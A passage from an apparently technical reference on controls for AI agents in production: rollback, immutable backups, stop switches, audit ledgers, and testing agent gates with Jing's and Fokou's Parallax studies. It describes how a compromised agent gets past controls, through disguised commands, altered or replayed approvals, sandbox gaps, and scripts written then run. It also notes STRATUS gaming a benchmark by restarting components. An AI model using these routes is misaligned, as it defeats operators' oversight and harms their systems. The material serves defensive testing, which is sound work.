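Restoring an agent to an earlier state can cause it to repeat actions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point but can reverse only some of the agent's effects on the world. An agent restored to a point before it made a payment may therefore pay again. The usual remedy is to give each request a unique identifier and have the receiving service ignore duplicates. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) calls a retry of an outside action safe only if repeating it has no further effect.

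### Agents that undo failed repairs

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a set of agents that repair cloud systems and undo repairs that make things worse. STRATUS measures how bad a fault is with a severity score:

μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service commitments, L the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights w reflect how much each matters. Before a repair, STRATUS records the state of the system. One agent then runs up to 20 commands while no other agent may change anything. The score may rise during the repair, for example from 12 to 18 while the agent empties a faulty machine, and then fall to 9. If the score ends no higher than it started, STRATUS keeps the repair. Otherwise an undo agent reverses the changes, latest first, and STRATUS tries another repair. STRATUS rejects commands that it cannot undo or replaces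 them with safer ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

The researchers ran STRATUS on 13 repair problems from a benchmark called AIOpsLab, using GPT-4o.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| Retries without undoing the last attempt | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Undo, then retry | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |

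Retrying helped little unless the agent first undid the changes from its failed attempt. The sample is small, and the model is from 2024. A current model would presumably need fewer retries and gain less from undoing failed attempts. On a second benchmark, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems. In eight problems, though, it exploited the fact that restarting the failed component removed the injected fault, which would not work for a real misconfiguration.

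STRATUS guarantees that a repair never leaves the system worse off, but only if undoing restores the old state exactly and nothing else is making changes. According to the paper, perfect undo remains hard in practice. The score used to compare the system before and after a repair also covers only what the operators measure. If an agent deleted records that nobody reads until the end of the month, no alert would sound and the repair would not be undone.

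Later systems tend to use rollback more narrowly. *ARBITER* (2026) rolled a service back in all ten test runs in which a new software version slowed it down. In the five runs where the new version waited without using the processor, the service recovered in about 80 seconds. ARBITER specifies the exact version to return to, because "the previous one" can be ambiguous after several changes.

An agent can identify a fault and still roll back too late. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) compares two agents facing the same type of fault in different applications. One rolled back within three minutes. The other identified the right service but first tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that a policy check rejected, and its rollback came too late to count. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver, 2026) describes a system that reverts harmful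 changes automatically. It saves the state before a change, monitors the service for the next few seconds and restores the saved state if the service gets worse. After two reverts, it waits for a person. The paper does not measure how much the automatic reverts help.

There is little evidence on rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

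### Backups the executor cannot destroy

The shop should not have to rely on a snapshot it cannot see, as DataTalks.Club did. It also should not keep its backups where one request can delete them along with the data, as PocketOS did.

It keeps its backups in a separate cloud account with different administrators. The executor can add copies there but cannot delete or overwrite them, and the agent has no access. Production credentials give no access to that account, however broad their permissions. The account also holds the key that decrypts the backups, because destroying the key would make every copy unreadable.

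A retention lock protects the backups from the second account's own administrators. The storage service blocks anyone from deleting or changing a copy before a set date, and nobody can bring that date forward. This guards against both a stolen administrator's password and an engineer following a model's bad advice. It also means the shop cannot remove a copy early, even if the copy contains something it shouldn't. The retention period has to be longer than a fault might go unnoticed. The shop keeps backups for 30 days, so they would not help restore records that an agent corrupted six weeks ago.

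Neither measure helps if the backup is unusable, as the makers of the Swedish TV show discovered. Once a month, the shop's engineers restore the latest backup to an isolated server, count the records, place a test order and time the process. The four hours on the approval page came from this test. The server must not be able to reach the real email or payment services, or the restored shop might start sending old confirmations. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends similar discipline when an agent changes its own configuration, and describes rollback as "a tested recovery procedure rather than an informal instruction".

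### Stopping partway

A person sometimes notices that an action is going wrong before any check detects it. In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should assume any advanced model they deploy could be compromised. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said someone in authority must always be able to stop a model, even in the middle of a task, as if pulling an emergency brake. Nadella would also keep the controls on a model's actions outside the model.

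Shutting down the model would not stop the shop's purge, because the executor no longer needs the model once it has an approved request. The executor therefore needs its own stop switch, which has to work even if the agent has crashed.

Stopping the executor partway through a change can do more harm than letting it finish. If the executor is replacing the database password and stops after changing it in the database but before changing it in the shop's software, the shop can no longer take orders. The shop has two ways to stop the executor. In an ordinary stop, the gate refuses new requests, and the executor finishes or undoes its current step before halting. An emergency stop kills the executor and revokes its credential at once. Engineers use it when the executor itself is doing the damage, and accept that they may have to repair a half-finished change. Rollback uses a separate credential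 that an engineer can activate, so that the emergency stop doesn't also prevent the repair.

Good procedures have few points where stopping is dangerous. The executor adds a new firewall rule before removing the old one, and it deletes each batch of orders in a database transaction, which either takes effect completely or not at all. The 20-command limit in STRATUS similarly keeps each risky period short.

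One engineer can stop the executor without asking, but restarting it takes two. They should not simply let the agent carry on. Mraz and colleagues point out that an agent restarted after a crash has lost its earlier reasoning, so it must start again or guess from the partial changes it finds. A reliable record of what had already happened gives both the agent and the engineers a better starting point.

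### The audit ledger

For each action, the ledger has to let an investigator reconstruct what the model asked for, who or what allowed it, and what then happened. The shop's entries cover:

- the full request, the session and whatever started the task
- the gate's decision, the version of the rules it applied and the readings it relied on
- each approval, with the approver's name and the digest
- the executor's temporary identity, the location of the recovery point, and the start, result and end of every step.

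The executor writes the start entry to the ledger before it acts, and if the ledger is unavailable, it does not act. If the executor crashes mid-action, the ledger contains a start entry with no end entry, so engineers know where to look. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) similarly marks each logged action as incomplete or complete.

The gate, approval service, broker and executor can each add entries to the ledger under their own identity, but none can edit or delete them. The agent cannot write to the ledger. The gate copies the agent's requests into it, including the model's stated reasons, as unchecked claims. The ledger has its own account and retention lock, and the people who run the executor do not administer it. Since nobody can remove an entry, entries must not contain credentials or customers' details.

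Each component numbers its entries, so a jump from 41 to 43 reveals a missing one. Each entry also includes a digest of the entry before it. Altering an old entry changes its digest, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Neither check detects the deletion of the most recent entries, so every few minutes the ledger sends its latest number and digest to a separate system. If nothing arrives, that system raises an alarm, even if no one has requested any actions.

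These checks cannot find actions missing from the ledger, so the shop also compares the ledger with the cloud provider's own log every hour. If the provider's log shows a deleted volume and the ledger has no matching request, someone has bypassed the gate, perhaps with a forgotten token. The comparison also exposes an executor that misreports what it did. The Australian Signals Directorate advises using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs.

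### The purge

The snapshot protects the whole volume, but restoring it would erase every order placed since 10:30. So the executor also copies each batch to the backup account and confirms the copy before deleting the originals. It deletes a record only if its version number still matches the copy. The storage service deletes the copies after 48 hours. Until then, the shop can restore old orders without touching new ones. Moving the records to another table on the same volume would be simpler, but it would free no space, and the volume will be full in about 32 hours.

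After each batch, an automated test buys something as an invented customer whose first order dates from 2014.

| Time | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:30 | Recheck, dry run and snapshot | 38,400,000 records, as approved |
| 10:35 | Batch 1, 10 GB | 3,200,000 records deleted; test purchase succeeds |
| 10:40 | Batch 2, 10 GB | 3,200,000 records deleted; test purchase succeeds |
| 10:45 | Batch 3, 10 GB | 3,200,000 records deleted; test purchase fails |
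| 11:00 | Restore batches 3, 2 and 1 | 9,600,000 records back; test purchase succeeds |
| 11:01 | Revoke the credential | Ledger entry closed as "rolled back" |

The checkout program looks up a customer's first order to calculate a loyalty discount and crashes if that order is missing. The model had written that nobody used these records. The dry run could not have revealed the mistake because it never ran the checkout program.

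The executor restores all three batches because it cannot determine which of them caused the failure. Customers whose first orders were in the first two batches had already been unable to check out, some for nearly half an hour, and restoring the records may not recover those sales.

The approval is now used up, so once someone has fixed the checkout program, a second attempt would need a new request and two new approvals. The disk has 32 hours of space left, so the engineers can first find out what is writing 6 GB an hour.

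## Testing whether the separation holds

The failed purge was a fair test of the shop's rollback, but it didn't show whether the gate would stop an attack, because nobody was trying to get past it. The engineers have to attack the system themselves to find that out before an outsider does.

### Leaving the model out

One way to test the separation is to send an agent hostile messages and documents and see what it does. Fokou tried this on Parallax, a personal agent with a validator between its model and its tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B all refused every harmful task with the validator on or off, so attack success was 0% in every set-up and the validator never had to block anything.

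This reflects well on the models, but it doesn't show whether the boundary holds. *GreyZone* (2026) notes that whether planted text does harm depends on both how the agent interprets the text and the controls around the agent. A test that goes through the model cannot separate the effects of the two. A much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, went along with harmful requests in a brief trial, and a cleverer attack might get a large model to do the same.

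Fokou therefore removed the model from the test and used a test program to submit harmful actions directly to the validator, as if an attacker already controlled everything the model produces. Fokou calls this Assume-Compromise Evaluation, and it suits any design claimed to be safe whatever the model does. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) sets a similar standard, under which the argument for a system's security should hold across models and must not rely solely on their good behaviour.

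The method can't predict how many incidents a team will have, because it doesn't estimate how often an attacker gets control of the model. It also can't show that the rules are right. The shop's checkout broke after the purge even though the gate, the approvers and the executor had all followed the procedure.

### What to count

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that take effect. A tester has to check for the effect itself, such as a missing file or an open firewall port, because a "deny" verdict does not prove that nothing happened. The total should exclude requests that could not have caused harm even on an undefended system.

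The wrongful refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that the controls block. Without this figure, controls that block every request would get a perfect score.

Testers also need to know what happens when part of the system breaks. A system fails closed if it does nothing when it can't get a decision, and fails open if it acts anyway. Testers can measure this by breaking parts on purpose and counting how often the system fails closed.

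These figures are easy to get badly wrong. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited a set of prompt injection tests and found that 39 of the 43 planted attacks never reached the agent. The tests still counted them as attacks. They also recorded a success whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if it used that tool for the user's legitimate task. When Shaw rescored 258 recorded runs by also checking the tool call's arguments, the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%.

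The same tests wrongly attributed ordinary errors, such as missing files, to the defences. One sign of this was that even the agent with no defences had a high rate of wrongful refusals, although it had no mechanism for refusing. Shaw recommends checking before each run that the attack can reach the agent and that both the legitimate task and the attacker's goal are achievable. The tester should then keep a full record of every call.

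Testing one route to the gate may not be enough. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) examined Oathpost, Shaw's own system, which can intercept an agent's actions in four places. All four are supposed to consult the same decision service. In five of the 1,360 generated cases, each containing an extremely large number, one interception point did not consult it. That point refused the call without recording a decision if the session was set to fail closed, but did not stop the call under the default setting, which fails open. The policy and the decision service were both correct, so a test of either would have missed the fault.

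Shaw also deliberately broke the interception points to see whether the tests would detect the faults. In 97 of 217 cases where a fault dropped an argument from the request, the decision stayed the same, and only comparing the recorded requests revealed the fault.

### Jing's 313 cases

Jing's study of September 2026 is the closest published test of the design this reference describes. A planner proposes actions, a policy gate rules on them, an executor carries them out and an auditor reviews the ledger. Jing assumes the agent is the attacker. It can submit any command, disguise what a command does, alter a file after someone has approved it and try to reuse an old approval, but it cannot change the gate, its rules or the ledger.

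The study uses 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 dangerous operations in disguise, 31 attacks on the approval process and 32 deliberate faults. Jing finalized the cases before testing any version of the system. The main results cover 117 of the disguised operations, excluding five that could not have run on any version.

The gate can allow a request, deny it or ask a person. Jing counts "ask" as a success for the attacker, on the assumption that a compromised agent may find a way to approve its own request. This is a strict test for a system where only people can approve requests, but it is better than assuming that people always refuse.

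Jing built eight variants, starting with direct execution and adding controls. These six have the most informative results:

| Variant | Disguised attacks that succeeded | 95% interval | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 94.0–99.5% | 0% |
| Filter on command text | 43.6% | 35.0–52.6% | 0% |
| Structured requests only (18 attacks) | 22.2% | 9.0–45.2% | 0% |
| Full architecture | 30.8% | 23.1–39.6% | 0% |
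| Full architecture, plus a last check of the approved file | 30.8% | 23.1–39.6% | 0% |
| The same, plus an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 4.1–14.0% | 11.1% |

The command filter stopped more than half of the attacks, and the full architecture stopped another 15. The full architecture still let 36 through, partly because it accepted shell commands as well as structured requests, so an attacker could choose the weaker route. The variant that accepted only structured requests looks better, since only 4 of 18 attacks succeeded, but the sample is too small to say by how much.

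Adding the sandbox, the only difference between the two variants, cut the number of successful attacks from 36 to 9. Many of the attacks it stopped referred to a protected file in unusual ways that the gate's rules did not recognise. The sandbox blocked these because it restricts the file operation itself, however the command is written. A sandbox would presumably help less in a system that never accepts shell commands.

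The sandbox also caused all the wrongful refusals. The gate would have allowed all 54 ordinary tasks, but the sandbox blocked six, partly because its list of permitted locations omitted the temporary folder, which the gate's list included. A team can avoid that mismatch by giving both the same list. Jing's uncorrected count of wrongful refusals was 11 of 54 (20.4%), which included five tasks that only read data but that the study had wrongly treated as attempts to write.

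The share of dangerous operations that the system wrongly allowed fell only from 31.1% with the command filter to 23.0% with the sandbox, a less encouraging result that gets little attention in the paper. Some of these operations were probably requests that the gate had sent to a person, since the scoring counts those as allowed.

### The simulated sandbox and the real one

The 7.7% comes from a simulation in which software predicted how the sandbox would respond to each attack. Jing then ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox, using a copy of the system. Only 66 tested the sandbox properly, because in the others the agent refused, the command could not run, or it ran without doing anything. Five of the 66 (7.6%) took effect.

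The close match is a coincidence. The simulation also predicted that five of the 94 attacks would succeed, but none of those five did, and five others succeeded instead. In the simulation, a sandbox that blocked writing to a location also blocked deleting there. The real sandbox blocked writing anywhere outside the working folder, but it blocked deletion only on the drive that held the folder. One attack deleted a decoy file on another drive without triggering any warning.

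That was the only clear escape. Three of the other four attacks deleted files inside the working folder, and stray files from the agent made the result of the fourth unclear. Still, an engineer who relied on the simulation would have estimated the failure rate about right but fixed the wrong problems.

Jing also ran 88 attacks both with and without the real sandbox. The sandbox stopped 45 attacks (51.1%) that went ahead without it, and no attack went ahead only when the sandbox was in place. In the first attempt at the runs without the sandbox, two attacks reached the live system and deleted a protected file. An automatic check detected the deletion, and Jing restored the file and repeated the runs, leaving out the attacks that could reach the live system.

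All of this took place on one Windows machine, with one version of its command shell. The study did not cover agents working together or attacks on the software supply chain.

### Written rules alone

Jing also tested three models without a gate. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra each received written instructions to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. They then judged 150 of the cases, five times each. Of the 59 disguised attacks in this sample, Opus 5 let through 53 (89.8%), DeepSeek 56 (94.9%) and GPT-6 Astra all 59.

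In these figures, a request for confirmation counts as letting the action through. GPT-6 Astra never refused an action, but it asked for confirmation in about a third of its calls. An attentive person answering those requests would have stopped some of the attacks. The result therefore applies best to an agent working unattended, where written rules gave almost no protection.

The scoring also overstates how well the models handled ordinary work. They failed to carry out at most one of 30 legitimate tasks, compared with 6 of 54 for Jing's full system with the sandbox. But Opus 5 asked for confirmation in 28% of its calls on those tasks and DeepSeek in 63%, which would soon annoy the people who had to answer.

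The models were also inconsistent. Even with settings meant to make their answers as repeatable as possible, they gave the same answer all five times in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. One successful trial of a prompt is therefore weak evidence that it will work again.

The models judged a smaller sample than the full system did, and Jing took a majority of their five answers, so the difference between 89.8% and 7.7% doesn't measure the benefit of the architecture. But the gap is much too large for the sampling to explain.

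### Four defects that reviewers had missed

Jing found four defects in the system by running the tests, and design review had caught none of them.

Two approval faults, the swapped file and the replayed approval, led Jing to tie each approval to one exact file and a single use. After Jing made the executor check the file again just before running it, the system blocked 90.3% of altered requests, up from 61.3%. In a test with real files, two of seven altered requests had deleted a decoy before the repair, and none ran afterwards. Replayed approvals had looked like legitimate actions in the overall results. The share of them that the system blocked rose from 77.8% to 100%.

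A programming error made two kinds of structured request fail every time. The system treated the error as a refusal, so the defect made it look stricter and would have improved its results in a test that counted only blocked attacks.

The last defect was in the ledger. It recorded everything when one component wrote at a time, but it lost 9.66% of the records when two wrote at once and 31.32% when eight did. The shop has four components that write to its ledger, and Jing measured a loss of 21.93% with four writing at once. Making each component wait its turn eliminated the losses, but each write took about four and a half times as long.

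The system failed closed in 87.5% of the tests with deliberate faults. For a while Jing measured only 81.2%, although the system had not got worse. A code change had stopped one of the faults from occurring, but the test still scored the system's response to it.

### Parallax

Fokou's design, published in April 2026, rests on four principles:

- The process that reasons cannot execute anything, and the process that executes does no reasoning.
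- An independent validator checks every action before it runs.
- Sensitive data carries a label that follows it through later steps, so that the validator can notice when a password is about to leave the machine.
- The system saves the old state before any destructive action.

The validator has four tiers, and an action goes only as far as it needs to.

1. Fixed rules allow or deny the clear cases according to the type of action and its target.
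2. A pattern matcher looks for known attacks, while a small trained classifier looks for signs of prompt injection. Either can block the action.
3. A separate language model judges what is left. It receives only the action and none of the conversation, which gives an attacker less to work with. By default it can make 100 judgements a day.
4. A person decides the rest. If nobody answers within five minutes, the answer is no.

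Fokou sent the validator 280 harmful actions and 50 legitimate ones. With the default settings, it blocked 277 of the harmful actions (98.9%) and none of the legitimate ones. The language model caused all three misses. It rated one file deletion as low-risk, accepted a web request to a plausible address, and classified a command that lists environment variables as a harmless read. The last mistake could expose passwords on an operations server.

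The strictest setting blocked all 280 attacks but also refused 18 of the 50 legitimate actions (36%). The classifier caused 14 of those refusals. It had learned to recognise injected text, not dangerous actions, and it misclassified ordinary file contents, emails and web requests as attacks. The default setting avoids this by skipping the classifier for seven types of action and sending them to the language model. Few operations teams would tolerate the strictest setting for long, and a team that switched off the validator would have no protection.

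Fokou acknowledges several other limitations. The validator checks the command that starts a script but not the script itself, so a compromised agent could write harmful code in one step and run it in the next. A label protects data only if a rule identifies that data as sensitive. The system cannot take back an email or a request to another company once it has been sent. Because the validator and the tools share one trusted process, anyone who takes over that process controls everything.

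The developers also adjusted the validator repeatedly before it scored 98.9%. According to OpenParallax's *Run History*, a page from the open-source project that implements the design, they tested the validator directly in ten successive runs, changing its rules and settings between runs but keeping largely the same cases. That is a sensible way to improve a product, and Fokou openly acknowledges closing gaps that early runs exposed. But the final score mainly shows that the validator can handle attacks its developers had already seen.

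In one of those runs, the developers switched the classifier off, and attack success rose to between 92% and 100% in three of the categories. According to OpenParallax's *ML Classifier*, they have since removed the classifier from the main program, which now relies on pattern rules at that tier by default. The published figure is therefore for an earlier version than the one people install today.

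The documentation differs from the paper in other ways. The paper says that every tier fails closed, but according to OpenParallax's *Tier 1*, the tier with the classifier and pattern matcher allows an action if both are unavailable. The paper also says that the agent can connect only to its model provider and the trusted process. According to OpenParallax's *Roadmap*, however, the program detects the Linux feature that would enforce this limit but does not yet use it. A team that chose the program based on the paper would have to test it to discover these differences.

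### Why the two results cannot be ranked

Parallax blocked 98.9% of attacks and Jing's system blocked 92.3%, but the two studies measured different things, so the higher figure doesn't mean Parallax is safer.

| | Jing | Fokou |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks behind the main figure | 117 disguised operations on Windows | 280 harmful actions in nine categories |
| What the study counted | Predicted outcomes, with some real runs as a check | The validator's verdicts |
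| A request sent to a person | Success for the attacker | Success for the defence |
| Attack success with no defence | 98.3% | 100%, by assumption |
| Use of the same cases while improving the system | Some | Extensive |

OpenParallax's *Test Suite Layout* counts a test as passed if the validator either blocks the harmful action or escalates it. Only one of the 280 cases reached a person, so the scoring of requests sent to people has little effect on the results.

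The choice of attacks matters much more. Jing's attacks mostly find new ways to express a forbidden command, which are hard for a gate that reads command text to catch. Fokou's include 60 reasonable-sounding requests with a harmful side effect, and attacks spread over several steps. Either system might do far worse on the other's attacks, as CaMeL did on a second benchmark.

Neither headline figure counts real effects. According to OpenParallax's *Methodology*, the program in Fokou's tests submits an action and records whether the validator would have let it run. That cannot reveal a fault like the one in Jing's sandbox, where a deletion succeeded even though the system's designer expected it to fail.

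Jing's test cases stayed fixed, but the main results come from the fourth version of the system and the seventh revision of its rules, so that system may also have been adjusted to fit its tests. A fair comparison would run both systems on the same machine against attacks that neither developer had seen. OpenParallax's developers plan to try two outside benchmarks, which would help.

### An acceptance test

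Whether an operator's own boundary holds is a simpler question than which design is better. A small team could answer it in a few days with about 60 harmful requests and 60 ordinary ones. The ordinary requests should come from past incidents. Someone who did not write the gate's rules should choose the harmful ones and hold back a third of them until the rules are final.

The team runs the test on a disposable copy of the production system, with decoy data and no route to the real system. Jing's deleted file is enough to justify this isolation. A test program runs under the agent's account and submits the requests in place of the model.

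| Test | What the team does | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Replace the gate with one that allows everything | Every harmful request does its damage and every ordinary one works; repair or replace any that don't |
| Way round | Search from the agent's account for credentials and for direct routes to servers and APIs | Nothing found can change the system |
| Attack | Restore the gate and send every harmful request by every available route, leaving requests for approval unanswered | No harmful effect on the copy; outright refusal of every operation the agent may never request |
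| Approvals | Alter approved requests, reuse old approvals and let others expire | None of them runs |
| Ordinary work | Send the ordinary requests, with someone to approve those that need it | At most 3 of 60 refused, and no urgent repair among them |
| Broken parts | Stop the gate, vault, approval service and ledger one at a time, then kill the executor during a change | No new action starts without a decision and a ledger entry; the team can finish or undo the interrupted change |
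| Records | Have every component write to the ledger at once, then compare it with the cloud provider's log | Nothing missing and nothing unexplained |

The limit of three wrongful refusals is a judgement call, and a team with a busy night shift might want a lower one. The attack test should allow no successes, because an attacker who finds one request that works can send it again. Jing's system and Parallax with its default settings both fail by that standard. Parallax with its strictest setting would pass the attack test but fail on ordinary work.

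Zero is a more realistic target for the shop than for either of those systems. They have to check almost any command or file operation an agent might try, whereas the shop's gate has a short list of operations with fixed limits.

The team should also count how many harmful requests were held for human approval. These are not test failures, but people approve most of what they see. If 20 of the 60 attacks were held for approval, the rules leave too much to the approvers.

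If none of 60 test attacks succeeds, the true success rate for attacks of the same kind could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. With 300 attacks, it could be as high as about 1%. Real attackers will also try methods the test doesn't include, so any new method found in an incident or a published study should become a new test case.

If a language model helps decide what the gate allows, the team should send each request several times, though one run is enough for fixed rules. According to OpenParallax's *Reproducing Run-013*, the overall figures can vary by up to two percentage points when people repeat the published test, because the model in the third tier doesn't always give the same verdict.

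The team should repeat the whole test after any change to the gate, the executor or their permissions. If the team only switches to a new model, the attack test results remain valid because no model took part in that test. The team should still repeat the test of ordinary work with the new model writing the requests, because it may write them in ways the rules don't cover.
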